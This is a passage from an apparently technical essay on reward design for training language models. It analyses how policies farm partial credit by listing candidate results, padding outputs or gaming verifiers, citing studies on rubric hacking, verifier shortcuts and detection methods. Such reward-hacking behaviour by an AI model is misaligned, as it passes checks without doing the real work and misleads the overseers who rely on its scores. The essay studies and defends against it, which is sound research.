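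The checker has to choose this starting point without looking at the reference list. If it tried every chain and kept the one with the most matches, a policy could write several competing derivations and get credit for whichever matched best. When two chains are equally long, the checker can take the last one or require the policy to mark one result as its furthest progress.

The rule for unfinished attempts also affects whether a policy finishes. Suppose an output has three correct, connected results and then guesses a compression without deriving it. Walking back from the guess reaches none of the three results, so the output would have earned more by stopping before the guess. Using the furthest point for every output whose answer isn't connected to its working removes this penalty. The guess then leaves the reward unchanged, unless a correct final answer earns separate credit.

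## When credit for intermediate results outweighs solving the problem

A policy may stop trying to solve the problem even when the final answer earns more reward than all the intermediate results together. If the policy rarely reaches the answer, it rarely receives that larger reward, and it may earn more on average by listing candidate intermediate results.

### The break-even solve rate

Suppose the reward for the incline problem pays 0.1 for each of the four intermediate values and 0.6 for the compression, which the policy enters in its own slot. A list that covers all four values and leaves the slot blank earns 0.4. An honest attempt solves the problem with probability s and then earns 1. When it fails, suppose it still finds one of the four values and earns 0.1. Its expected reward is

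s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.1 + 0.9s

This is less than 0.4 when s is below 1/3, so a policy that solves fewer than a third of such problems earns more by listing.

Giving the intermediate values less weight lowers this threshold. If their total weight is w and failed attempts still find a quarter of them, the break-even solve rate is 0.75w / (1 − 0.25w).

| Total weight of the intermediate values | Solve rate below which the list earns more |
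|---|---|
| 0.8 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 16% |
| 0.1 | 7.7% |
| 0.02 | 1.5% |

Designers use partial credit on problems with low solve rates, so its weight, w, would have to be tiny. On the earlier 20-step problem, which the policy solves 1.2% of the time, w would have to stay below 0.016.

GRPO also limits what a lower weight can achieve. When the other seven attempts fail, a list gets an advantage of +2.65 whatever the weight w. The weight changes the list's advantage only if another attempt succeeds. If one of the seven solves the problem, the list's advantage is +0.5 at w = 0.4 and −0.34 at w = 0.02.

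Even strong models can solve fewer than a third of long tasks. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on 69 programming tasks. Each task had 5 to 15 steps, and the model had to build on its own code from earlier steps. Models often passed individual steps, but the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed every step in only 18.5% of attempts, and 38 tasks were not solved by any model. Because this is a coding benchmark and not a training experiment, it shows only that such solve rates occur.

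### An attempt with a list attached

The break-even calculation assumes that a policy either lists candidates or attempts the problem. A policy that does both earns 0.4 + 0.6s on average, which is 0.3(1 − s) more than the honest attempt alone. Adding the list therefore raises the average at every solve rate below 100%. At a 90% solve rate, the gain is 0.03.

The one-third threshold therefore matters only when listing intermediate results competes with solving the problem, for example for space in the output. If writing the list lowers the solve rate from s to s − d, the policy still gains from the list as long as d is less than (1 − s)/2. For example, a policy with a solve rate of 50% would gain even if writing the list cut that rate to 26%.

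The list also weakens the incentive to improve. Raising the solve rate by one percentage point adds 0.009 to the expected reward of an honest attempt, but only 0.006 if the output already contains the list.

### Progressive point matching

Fu and colleagues make the most developed case for paying for intermediate results on problems that a policy cannot yet solve. In their progressive point matching, a language model first turns one reference solution per problem into a list of points, usually 6 to 12, and draws a graph of which points depend on which. On problems without natural turns, the training program divides each output into four chunks of equal length, and a judge model counts the points that the output has reached by the end of each chunk. If m_k is the count after chunk k, the reward for that chunk is

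r_k = m_k − m_(k−1)

A point also counts as reached once the output has reached every point that depends on it, so the final answer earns full credit.

The chunk rewards add up to the total number of points, much as in recall. But training reinforces only the chunk where a new point appeared, not the whole output, so text that contributed nothing in other chunks no longer shares the credit. A list that fills its own chunk still receives all the credit for its matches.

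Fu and colleagues compare rewards by their signal-to-noise ratio, the size of the average update relative to its random variation. They assume that a policy reaches each of n points with probability p once it has reached the points before it. With an outcome reward, the ratio shrinks like p^(n/2). With one partial-credit score per output, it shrinks only like 1/√n, under some conditions on the graph. With credit for each turn, it stays roughly constant when every point depends on the previous one and grows like √n when the points are independent.

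For p = 0.8, going from 5 points to 40 reduces the ratio about 50-fold under an outcome reward and 2.8-fold under a single partial-credit score. The number of samples needed for a given precision grows with the inverse square of the ratio, so it rises about 2,500-fold under the outcome reward and 8-fold under the partial-credit score.

In this calculation, the policy attempts each point in order, either reaching it or failing, and cannot list candidates. The result describes how clear a training signal the credit for points provides, and that signal would be just as clear if the policy earned its points from a list.

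The next table gives success rates, in percent, for a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the synthetic word problems described earlier, after equal amounts of training.

| Training reward | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Final answer only | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Correctness of each chunk | 32.9 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Points, one score per output | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
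| Points, credited by chunk | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |

The point-based rewards in this table also include the outcome reward. When Fu and colleagues removed it, the success rate at length 24 fell from 19.1% to 6.3%, barely above the starting model. They explain that the policy learns from the outcome reward to format its answer and finish within the token limit. They had also dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and restoring it reduced the success rate from 19.1% to 7.1%.

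With one score per output and five equally weighted points, a full solution earns 2 when an outcome reward of 1 is added, and the four intermediate points alone earn 0.8. The split is 40/60, as in the incline example, and the break-even rate is again one third. But these word problems are a mild test of farming, because although about 60% of the links between quantities in each problem are distractors, a policy that worked out every quantity it could would collect all the points and also find the answer.

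A harder test used 382 mathematics problems that a model with 4 billion parameters had never solved in 16 attempts of about 8,000 tokens each. Fu and colleagues trained the model with a limit of about 4,000 tokens and tested it with a limit of 16,000. They appear to have rewarded points alone in this test.

| Training reward | Solved in one attempt (%) | Solved in at least one of eight (%) |
|---|---|---|
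| None (starting model) | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| Final answer only | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| Final answer, with hints from the reference solution | 1.2 | 6.3 |
| Points, without full credit for the final answer | 2.1 | 9.3 |
| Points | 3.5 | 14.8 |

About 95% of outputs contributed to training when the policy earned points for intermediate results, compared with 0.2% with an outcome reward. The policy learned to solve problems on which it had almost never succeeded, which is the best evidence that failed attempts should keep some credit. The results don't show how the outputs earned their points, so the policy may also have learned to list candidate results to some extent.

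The gains were small on problems that the starting model could already solve about 16% of the time. On held-out problems from that set, the model trained with points solved 45.9%, compared with 44.1% for the model trained on final answers. On two sets of competition problems, the model trained with points scored 2.5 percentage points higher on one and 2.5 lower on the other.

### What the guarantee leaves out

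Fu and colleagues prove that their reward has the same best policies as an outcome reward, but the proof assumes that some policy reaches the answer almost surely. Suppose instead that no policy can solve the incline problem more than 20% of the time within the token limit, and that the limit is too short for both a list and an attempt. Under the 40/60 split, the list earns 0.4 and the attempt earns 0.28, even though an outcome reward would favour the attempt.

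Fu and colleagues describe a similar limit. They suggest that when the token budget is too short to finish, a policy does best under their reward by maximizing partial progress. With a medium budget, the policy tends to guess an answer early and stop, as the policy trained with 8,000 tokens did on the hard problems. The proof applies only with a long budget. They place their synthetic tasks mostly in the long-budget group and their mathematics experiments in the other two, so the proof does not cover their most striking result.

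The proof also requires that a correct final answer earn every point. But the prompt for drawing the graph tells the model not to let a final answer make specific derivations redundant, and the guarantee doesn't hold for a graph that follows this instruction. The example in the same prompt contradicts the instruction, because tracing its rules back from the final answer covers nine of the ten points. If the graph follows the example, a lucky guess at the answer earns almost full marks.

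The judge's prompt doesn't penalize surplus claims. It instructs the judge to grade each point separately, ignore whether the reasoning was sound, and answer yes if any part of the output satisfies the point. The judge should answer no only if it is certain that no part does. "The normal force is 19.6 N, or 17.0 N, or 9.8 N" would therefore pass a point that requires any one of those values. The judge must quote its evidence, which guards against crediting claims that aren't in the output, but it can still quote the correct value from a list.

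Fu and colleagues chose this prompt because it tracked progress better than a standard grading prompt. They gave the policy different amounts of the reference solution, from none to all of it, estimated its chance of finishing from there, and compared that estimate with the judge's count. The rank correlation was 0.856, against 0.768 for the standard prompt. But the judged outputs continued genuine solutions and came from a policy that had not trained on the judge's count, so the test was unlikely to expose a weakness to lists of candidate results.

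### Extra rewards that cancel out

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out a form of extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. In their potential-based shaping, the designer gives every state a potential Φ, which could be 0.1 for each intermediate value found so far. Each step then earns an extra

Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

and the potential returns to zero when the output ends. The list collects 0.4 as it states the four values and pays back 0.4 at the end. Fu and colleagues point out that their own reward matches this scheme except at the last step, where failed attempts keep what they have earned.

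Deducting the partial credit later removes the incentive to list candidates, but it also removes that credit from the output's total. If GRPO gives one score to each output, a group of failed attempts ties at zero, as it would under an outcome reward. Shaping can still help methods that learn from individual steps, because the credit comes at an earlier step than the deduction.

*Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) adapts two later versions of this idea to step scores. Generalized Reward Matching subtracts the output's average step score from each step's score. Scores of 1, 1, 1 and −1 become 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5, which add up to zero. If a padded solution has fifteen steps and all are correct, each step's score becomes zero, so the padding adds no reward.

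Their other method, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping, keeps partial credit but caps it so that a wrong output always earns less in total than a right one. The cap would not change the incline reward, which already gives the list 0.4 and a full solution 1. Ranking right outputs above wrong ones doesn't stop a weak policy from listing, because that policy can't reliably produce right outputs.

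Forbes and colleagues tested both methods without training a model, using about 84,000 existing answers to 5,750 questions, with each step labelled 1 or −1. When they added the step scores to the outcome reward, 3.2% of the answers were wrong but had the highest total for their question, and another 44.8% were right but scored below the highest total. Both methods removed all such cases. With the delta mechanism from Gao and colleagues, 13.5% of the answers were wrong but tied for the highest total. For Generalized Reward Matching, the result follows from the arithmetic, because the step scores add up to zero and only the final answer can make the totals differ.

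### Credit only when the answer is right

Outcome gating is simpler. It gives credit for intermediate results only if the final answer is correct, so the list scores zero and the honest attempt scores s. Adding a list to the attempt doesn't raise its score if a correct solution already states all four values.

The drawback is that intermediate credit can only rank the successful attempts. On hard problems, a group without a correct answer therefore gives the model as little to learn from as it would under an outcome reward.

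Zeng and colleagues use a gate for steps in which a model has to speed up existing code. They multiply a correctness mark by a speed mark, each 0 or 1. Little is lost by withholding credit for speed when the output is wrong, because fast code with wrong output is useless. But a correct normal force is worth learning even when the compression is wrong, so a gate that withheld credit for it would lose more.

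Requiring a correct final answer before giving partial credit is less effective when that answer is easy to guess. Wang and colleagues rewarded critiques only when the model's verdict was right, but the verdict was a choice between two responses, and the model still learned to add surplus critiques.

### Credit up to the first error

*Save the Good Prefix* describes a method that gives some credit to failed attempts. When an output has a wrong answer, a process reward model looks for the first wrong step. The text before that step gets a reward of 0.5, and the text after it gets nothing. Every part of a correct output gets 1.

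The researchers examined 3,000 failed outputs from training and found that 88% had at least one correct step before the first error. On average, 34% of the steps came before that error. They also restarted the model from these correct beginnings on 30 competition problems. On eight problems that the model had failed in all 32 attempts, at least one restart led to a solution. The comparison favors the restarts, because each beginning got 32 continuations and a problem could have up to 32 beginnings. A thousand fresh attempts might also have solved some of those eight problems.

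In training from three starting models, the method beat an outcome reward by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average across eight mathematics benchmarks. A reward that mixed the final answer with the average step score did worse than the outcome reward for all three models. In a simplified tree of reasoning steps with few correct paths, an outcome reward provably needs at least about 2^H/H samples to learn a solution with H steps, while the method needs at most about H, ignoring smaller factors. For a 20-step solution, these bounds are roughly 52,000 and 20 samples.

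Ending credit at the first error also works well against hedging on sub-results. If a list gives three candidates for each quantity in random order, at least one of its first two entries is wrong. The list earns 0.1 if the first entry is right and nothing otherwise, or 0.03 on average. Adding the list after a failed attempt earns nothing more, because the error in the attempt has already ended the credit.

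The method in *Save the Good Prefix* would still reward true but needless statements. An output that restates the problem and lists correct facts contains no error, so nearly all of its text would count as a good beginning. Each token in that text would be reinforced as strongly as a token in the opening of a real attempt, and the output would avoid the penalty that follows a mistake. The method also stops giving credit when a model mistakenly writes 19.6 N, even if the model then corrects it, unless the final answer is right.

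### Easy criteria and a missed critical one

Listing candidate results is one way a model can earn easy credit while missing what matters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar failure in models trained on medical questions. For each question, a judge model checked the answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was a weighted sum of the results. A policy could therefore miss the one urgent recommendation and make up the points with general advice.

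After training, the researchers measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria for each question, similar to those in the reward. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians wrote and training didn't use, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. A language model scored both. The table shows results for a model with 4 billion parameters.

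| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups with graded credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
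| A single group for everything | 36.9 | 33.5 |

With a weighted sum, coverage rose while appropriateness fell by more than half. Answers became about four times as long. In one reply to a message about a baby's fever, the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria. Length alone doesn't explain the drop, because shorter answers scored almost as badly.

The problem was evident in the reward before any training. The researchers edited 300 answers from the starting model and found that adding the name of a relevant item, without discussing it, raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

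The remedy sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of medical care. An answer earns credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent treatment. This recovered 10.8 points of appropriateness, but the model remained well below its starting score. Credit still adds up across groups, so extra material can still raise the score. Graded credit within each group did about as well as all-or-nothing credit, and so did one overall score from the judge. The improvement seems to come more from no longer scoring each criterion alone than from strictness.

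The science results are closer to those in physics. Some science criteria require work, such as deriving a threshold energy, and merely naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 edits. Adding correct material that no criterion required still raised the reward by 10.8 points, which resembles padding. Appropriateness fell by 11.2 points in science, compared with 28.9 in medicine. Grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points in science, while the rewritten groups recovered 7.5. It is uncertain whether the science answers became worse overall, because one of the two judges who saw no criteria preferred the starting model in 90% of comparisons and the other preferred it in 1%.

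Grouping intermediate results so that they earn credit only together would not, by itself, stop a model from earning credit with a complete list. If the four intermediate values on the incline form one group, a list that contains all of them still earns 0.4, while a failed attempt with one right value now earns nothing. The model must therefore solve the problem 40% of the time, up from 33%, for attempting it to earn as much as listing. Grouping does deny credit to shorter lists that miss the harder values. It also denies credit to complete lists if a failure clause voids the group whenever the output gives competing values for a quantity.

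An all-or-nothing group also gives a weak policy less signal. Suppose the policy finds each of four values independently with probability 0.3. If the values are summed with equal weight, raising the probability of finding one of them increases the expected reward by 25% of the group's weight per unit of probability. In an all-or-nothing group, the increase is only 0.3³, or 2.7%, because the other three values must also be right. In the medical runs with a single group of values, about two thirds of the sampled groups of outputs had identical rewards and so provided no training signal.

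### What failed attempts can still earn

The next table applies each rule to the incline reward for a policy with a 20% solve rate. The list gives three candidates for each quantity in random order. When a response contains both an honest attempt and a list, the attempt comes first. A failed attempt finds one right value before its first error. Under the committed-value rule, the listing policy has to choose one candidate, and it chooses at random.

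| Rule | List alone | Honest attempt | Attempt plus list | One right value, then failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for any right value | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| One committed value per quantity | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Potential-based shaping | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Credit only with a right answer | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Credit up to the first error | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
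| One all-or-nothing group | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0 |
| The same group, void if values conflict | 0 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0 |

The last column shows the signal that remains when every attempt in a group fails. Shaping, gating and the single group reduce it to zero for this attempt. Committed values and first-error credit preserve it and still remove the advantage of listing candidates at this solve rate. But committed values need fixed slots, which reveal part of the solution, and first-error credit needs a judge that can find mistakes in any derivation.

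The medical runs are an argument for strict rules, because training with easily obtained credit made a policy score lower on the physicians' criteria than it did before training. Gating or shaping would at least keep the reward tied to the answer, and a designer could obtain some successes in other ways, such as by starting with easier problems. But in Fu and colleagues' experiment, the outcome reward did not change the solve rate on the hardest problems, while partial credit with a permissive judge raised it from 0.4% to 3.5%.

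The two results may differ because a policy could earn points more easily on the medical tasks than on the mathematical ones. Naming a medical item takes one phrase and brings the answer no closer to the right decision. Earning a point in a long mathematical derivation usually takes work that a solution also needs. Physics problems contain both kinds of result. The normal force on an incline takes almost no work to find, but the speed at the bottom normally requires most of the solution. Moving weight from early results to later ones would reduce the reward for a short list, but it would also weaken the signal for a policy that has only begun to get the early steps right.

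## Detecting the behaviour in outputs and training runs

As long as failed attempts keep some credit, a policy can learn to collect it by listing candidate intermediate results. Reward alone can't reveal this, because it also rises when the policy makes real progress. Other measurements of the same outputs can help distinguish the two, although most of them occasionally flag genuine attempts too.

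### Measures on a single output

Besides precision, a developer can calculate three measures from the output, the reference list and a record of which claims depend on which:

- Values per quantity is the average number of different values, after unit conversion, that the output gives for each named quantity.
- Unused credit is the share of the output's credit that comes from claims on which its final answer does not depend.
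- Decoy hits are matches with decoys, plausible wrong values that the developer stores alongside the reference list.

For the incline problem, a developer could choose one decoy per quantity. Using the full weight as the normal force gives decoys of 19.6 N for the normal force and 3.92 N for friction. Leaving out friction gives an acceleration of 4.90 m/s², a speed of 7.00 m/s and a compression of 0.443 m.

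| Output | Values per quantity | Wrong values | Precision | Unused credit | Decoy hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0% | 0 |
| Correct solution that first writes 19.6 N, then 17.0 N | 1.2 | 1 | 0.83 | 0% | 1 |
| Energy solution | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0% | 0 |
| Correct solution padded to 15 steps | 1.0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0% | 0 |
| Solution with one early mistake | 1.0 | 5 | 0 | No credit | 0 |
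| List of 15, committed to 0.358 m | 3.0 | 10 | 0.33 | 80% | 2 |

The list contains ten wrong values and the correct solution contains none, but a solution with a single early mistake contains five. Precision is the same for the list and the padded correct solution. Values per quantity and unused credit both separate the list from everything else in the table, although a policy could lower the first by renaming quantities and the second by declaring false links.

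Decoys depend on the developer's predictions of likely mistakes. The list hits only two of the five decoys because none of its candidates leaves out friction. Decoys work better against blind guessing. At a 10% tolerance, the earlier grid of 35 numbers would hit all five decoys and all five reference values. If a policy hits decoys about as often as reference values, most of its credit probably comes from guessing.

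The model loses credit for the pitfalls in Tian and colleagues' checklists, but hitting a decoy doesn't change its reward. Training therefore doesn't push the model to avoid decoys, so they remain useful as a measure. Honest outputs will still hit some decoys, for example by ignoring friction to get an upper limit on the compression, so the hit rate over thousands of outputs is more informative than any single hit.

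### Signs over a training run

Credit that rises while final-answer accuracy stays flat is the most obvious warning sign, but genuine improvement can produce the same curves on long problems. Suppose a policy earns 1/20 of the credit for each step it gets right before its first mistake in a 20-step problem. If its success rate per step rises from 0.5 to 0.7, its average credit rises from 0.05 to 0.12, but it still solves fewer than one problem in a thousand. A developer can distinguish the two cases by rescoring the same outputs and counting only one committed value per quantity. Genuine improvement raises both scores, whereas listing more candidates mainly raises the original score.

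Another sign is a growing number of claims per output, but this also happens when a policy learns to write out steps it used to skip, which can improve its answers. Falling precision is similarly ambiguous, because the policy may have found a method that the reference solution doesn't use or started to check its work. Reading a sample of the surplus claims helps, because conflicting values for one quantity suggest hedging, while true statements could be checks, steps in another method or padding.

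Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, had good reason to expect padding and looked for it. A language model wrote 50 reward functions, and they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with each one alongside fixed rewards for format and correct answers. The best of the 50 gave 1 point for one line of reasoning, 2 for two and 3 for three or more, regardless of what the lines said.

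On 1,319 grade-school problems, the trained model wrote 6.1 lines on average. Correct responses averaged 6.5 lines and incorrect ones 5.5. Lines with arithmetic made up 63% of the reasoning in correct responses and 51% in incorrect ones. Ahmadi and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't support the simplest form of padding, though they don't rule out subtler ones.

However, the reward gave the model little reason to pad, because it didn't count blank lines and gave no credit for lines after the third. Ahmadi and colleagues also don't report the model's line count before training, so the audit doesn't show whether the count grew. A harder test would use the rewards that led to step inflation in Rahman and colleagues' experiments.

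### Eight checkers and a known true score

Researchers usually can't tell how well such signs work, because they don't know the true quality of each output. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can calculate that quality. A model explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can work out exactly which features decided each one. An explanation's true score is essentially the F1 of the features it cites, with deductions for excess length or a wrong decision.

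They trained a model with about 4 billion parameters for 150 steps, using either this exact score or one of seven degraded checkers as the reward. Before this training, the model's true score was 0.731 on rule sets excluded from training. Where the table gives two scores, they come from separate runs.

| Checker used as the reward | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency: do the cited features settle the decision? | 0.667, 0.639 |
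| Recall only | 0.692 |
| Decision only, ignoring the reasons | 0.714 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% | 0.641 |
| One access rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Similar features merged | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language model reads the citations | 0.865 |

The model exploited the sufficiency and recall-only checkers, neither of which penalizes surplus features. The recall-only checker gave the trained model a score of 0.974, while its true score was 0.692. In the three runs with these checkers, the average number of cited features rose to between 7.4 and 8.6, while every other run ended at 5.4 or lower. One late explanation from a sufficiency run cited eight features when three had decided the case.

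The explanations became shorter at the same time, from about 70 words to 60 in the recall-only run. A developer who tracked only output length would have missed the padding that counting claims would have revealed.

The other harmful checkers failed differently. The decision-only checker soon gave nearly every output full marks, so in 137 of the 150 steps the outputs tied and the model learned nothing. Random misreading weakened the training signal, but the model didn't pad. The last three checkers in the table did little or no harm. They often gave the wrong score but mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones, and GRPO mainly uses the ranking. The language model judge had only one run, so its result is weak evidence about other judges.

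Arunkumar and colleagues repeated much of the experiment in a second implementation. Training on sufficiency gave a lower true score than training on the exact checker in all ten comparisons, but the gap was only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the first set of runs. They could not explain why the gap was smaller. In the second implementation's one direct comparison, training on recall alone lowered the true score more (by 0.12) than training on sufficiency did (by 0.08).

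F1 doesn't always reveal padding. In tests on real access policies, the model trained on sufficiency had the highest F1, 0.779, because citing nearly everything happened to score well on those cases. Its precision, 0.702, tied for the lowest.

The recall-only run is the closest of these experiments to a controlled test of the argument for listing. It is still an analogy for physics, because the model chose from a fixed set of candidates, as in the object-detection task.

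The researchers also tested each checker before training any model on it. They prepared explanations with known citations, including accurate, incomplete and padded ones, and some that cited only irrelevant features. They calculated how often a checker preferred the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half. This selection error was 0.50 for the decision-only checker, 0.21 for sufficiency, 0.13 for recall and at most 0.05 for merged features.

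A high selection error doesn't necessarily lead to padding. The checker that misread 30% of features had a selection error of 0.31, but the model didn't pad its explanations. The checkers that the model exploited also overrated explanations on average, so a developer should look at the direction of a checker's errors as well as their frequency.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) applies a similar idea to checkers of code and tool calls. It tests them before training by fuzzing, which means giving a program many deliberately unusual inputs to find its faults. For a physics reward, a developer could start by scoring the outputs in the incline table. If the list scores the same as the correct solution, the reward needs changing before training.

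### A panel of stronger judges

Most scientific problems have no exact checker for the whole solution. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used stronger judges instead. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own checklist of criteria. The reward came from a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, in some runs and from a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. Every 25 training iterations, a panel of three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the current model's outputs against the same checklists. These grades did not affect the reward.

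Their exploitation rate covers only the criteria that the training judge credits at one checkpoint but did not credit at the checkpoint before:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

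By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected about two thirds of the new credit. Two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise of about 25 points.

Random mistakes by the judge could explain part of this rise. They add some undeserved new credit at every checkpoint, and that credit becomes a larger share of the total when real improvement slows. But random mistakes would not explain why the weak judge's reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations, the model trained with the weak judge also lost a quarter of its gain after step 200.

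The exploitation rate has a serious gap when it is used to detect partial-credit farming. It only detects credit for content that the panel considers missing, and the 15-item list does contain 17.0 N. All three panel members would accept the match, so the exploitation rate would be zero.

Mahmoud and colleagues also ran a comparison that is more relevant to farming. They took the medical model trained with the strong judge and asked the panel to compare its answers with those of the starting model. With the checklist, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the starting model on 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, training had changed the scores as follows:

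| Quality | Change |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The trained model's answers were 2.8 times as long as the starting model's. In a sample of the checklists, about 90% of the weight went to content that an answer should include and less than 9% to errors that it should avoid, so even an accurate judge would mostly reward adding content. This evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not train a model on rebalanced checklists. For the comparison without checklists, they also told the judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, which may explain some of the preference for the starting model.

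Running a panel of three strong models is expensive, so the researchers also tested a cheaper measure. The model writes answers with the checklist in its prompt, and a program then compares the probabilities the model assigns to those answers with and without the checklist. The gap shrinks as the model learns what the checklists reward. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, so it was a good guide for when to stop training with a weak judge. But it would probably miss farming, because in the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking to the end even though judges without the checklist preferred the starting model.

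### Equivalent versions of a task

Another kind of test alters the task and leaves the output unchanged. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule explaining which ones go east, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The usual checker tests only whether the rule labels the given trains correctly, so a model can pass without finding any rule by listing the answers (train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east, and so on).

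Helff and colleagues exposed such lists by renaming every train and car and checking the same output again. Renaming doesn't affect a rule about red cars, but it makes a list of the old names fail. The researchers count an output as a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails the one with new names.

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 |
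| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B and 7B | 0 |
| Eight models presumed or known not to have trained on such rewards | 0 |

On the 250 hardest tasks, GPT-5 nano found a valid rule 3% of the time and took a shortcut 74% of the time. The usual checker would have given it 77%, well above the much stronger GPT-5's 50%.

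Helff and colleagues describe shortcuts as systematic in models trained by reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, but GPT-5 nano produced nearly three quarters of all the shortcuts they counted, and two of the OLMo models produced none. The researchers also had to assume how OpenAI trained its models.

The training comparison is better evidence. It used two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, each trained for about 500 steps, with only the checker used as the reward differing between them. With the usual checker, scores on the original and renamed tasks rose together until about step 250, then separated, ending about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the renamed-task checker, the gap stayed near zero.

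For a physics problem, the equivalent test would change the numbers, since renaming the block would reveal nothing. A program could set the slope to 40 degrees, recalculate the output's equations and compare the results with new reference values. This extends the earlier dependency test from one step to the whole solution. A list of bare numbers would fail because it has no equations to recalculate. A list of formulas such as mg, mg cos θ and mg sin θ could still pass, because it includes the right normal force at any angle.

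### The guess-and-check audit

Changing the numbers also wouldn't catch a model that remembers the right formula without deriving it. The conjecture about training in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* came from an audit of such solutions. The audit covered 3,528 solutions by 11 models to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from competitions and from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions.

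Three language models read each problem and solution, without the reference answer, and voted on whether the solution had replaced an essential step with a shortcut. If one of the three had written the solution, it did not vote, and the solution counted as a hack only if the other two both agreed that it was.

Whether a technique counts as a hack depends on how the solution uses it. One model hacked a chemistry problem by recalling thallium sulfate and checking only that its metal content was 81%, without calculating the figure for other candidate compounds. In another problem, a model's solution was legitimate because it first derived an equation for the unknown metal's mass, then tried iron and ruled out the alternatives.

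The rules exempt declared estimates, standard approximations and checks of every case. But a solution that openly assumes the key inequality still counts as a hack, because it skips the work the problem was meant to test. Guessing an incidental intermediate value does not count as a hack, so the audit would miss some attempts to collect partial credit by listing candidate results.

The judges flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam. Among correct answers to the harder problems, the flagged share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1.

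In physics, about 66% of the hacks were guessed formulas and only 0.7% were enumeration. These models had to submit one final answer, so the figures are weak evidence of how a policy would behave if every sub-result earned credit. The categories are also unreliable. When an earlier version of the judge and a human expert both flagged a solution, they chose the same category only 48% of the time.

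To test the judges, experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions, one expert per solution. The judges agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the solutions. They detected 61% of the hacks that the experts had found (58% in physics) and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions.

Because of the misses, *Right Answer, Wrong Method* calls all its rates lower bounds. With these error rates, they would be lower bounds only if more than about 30% of solutions were hacks, because below that level false alarms would outnumber misses. The real false-alarm rate is probably lower than 17%, because the sample deliberately included extra solutions that looked suspicious. On the textbook problems, the judges flagged very few solutions of any kind.

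An ordinary step checker is a poor substitute for these judges. When the researchers tried one on correct answers, it found errors in 53% of the honest solutions and none in 15% of the hacked ones. It can pass a hacked solution because a guess followed by accurate arithmetic contains no wrong step.

### When the detector becomes part of the reward

All these accuracy figures come from models that had not been trained against the detector. Once the detector's verdict affects the reward, training favours any output that the detector doesn't flag, whether or not the work is honest.

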